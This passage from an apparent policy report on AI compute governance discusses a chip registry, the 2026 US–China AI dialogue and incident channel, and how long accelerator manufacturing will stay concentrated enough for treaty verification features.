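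On balance, a club seems the better place to start, because its registry would help with export control even if China never joined. But its founders could easily make it impossible for China to join later. If BIS kept the registry and Nvidia alone vouched for the keys, China would have to rely on two of the institutions it trusts least. A neutral record-keeper and a second certificate in each chip would be easy to include at the beginning but difficult to add once tens of millions of accelerators were in use.

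### The US–China talks since September 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. A few days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

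In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agenda under which the US and China would warn each other of serious incidents, compare methods of testing advanced models before release, and discuss how to keep human judgment in control. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, and Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* give much the same list. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* attributes this to Bessent and notes that no written statement after the talks included it.

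None of these accounts mentions a chip registry, foundry inspections or any other way of verifying how many accelerators each country has. The two governments may have raised the subject privately, but there is no public sign of it. The topics they chose require little verification. Either side can test a warning channel by using it, and they can compare testing methods without knowing the size of each other's chip stocks.

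The political climate does not favour anything more ambitious. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, and Congress is preparing to tighten the controls on Chinese foundries. Still, if the United States one day found unexplained accelerators with SMIC dies in a third country, it could use the incident channel to ask about them.

### How long manufacturing will stay concentrated

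Ansari argues that governments can require new features in every accelerator only while a handful of companies in a few allied countries make nearly all of these chips. Ansari expects this period to end between about 2032 and 2036. By then, China may have built up its own industry, and developers may need fewer chips or be able to spread them over many small sites.

The features that a treaty most needs, such as a meter inside the chip that counts its calculations, do not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. If the work had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, it would finish between October 2031 and April 2034. The fastest programme would barely meet a 2032 deadline, and the slowest would miss it by about two years. Even the slowest would meet a 2036 deadline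 with nearly two years to spare.

The two dates are rough scenarios, and recent production figures fit the later one better. TSMC's share of foundry revenue reached a record in 2026, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. The new plants in Arizona and Texas belong to TSMC and Samsung, so they spread production geographically without adding companies. But Chinese chipmakers plan to increase their advanced output fivefold within two years. Rahman's results also suggest scattered training is already practical on a small scale.

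The argument applies less to serial numbers than to meters and off switches. Foundries can already write an identity into each die. Ansari classes physical inspection as deployable today and a chip registry as achievable in the near term. Scher and Thiergart think a registry of chip owners could be ready in less than a year. Such a registry lacks political agreement, which research cannot supply.

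The growing stock of chips is a more pressing reason to start a registry early. If Nvidia and Huawei merely kept up their estimated 2026 rate of about 7.4 million accelerators a year, delaying a shared registry from the start of 2027 to the start of 2032 would mean that about 37 million more chips left the factory before it existed.
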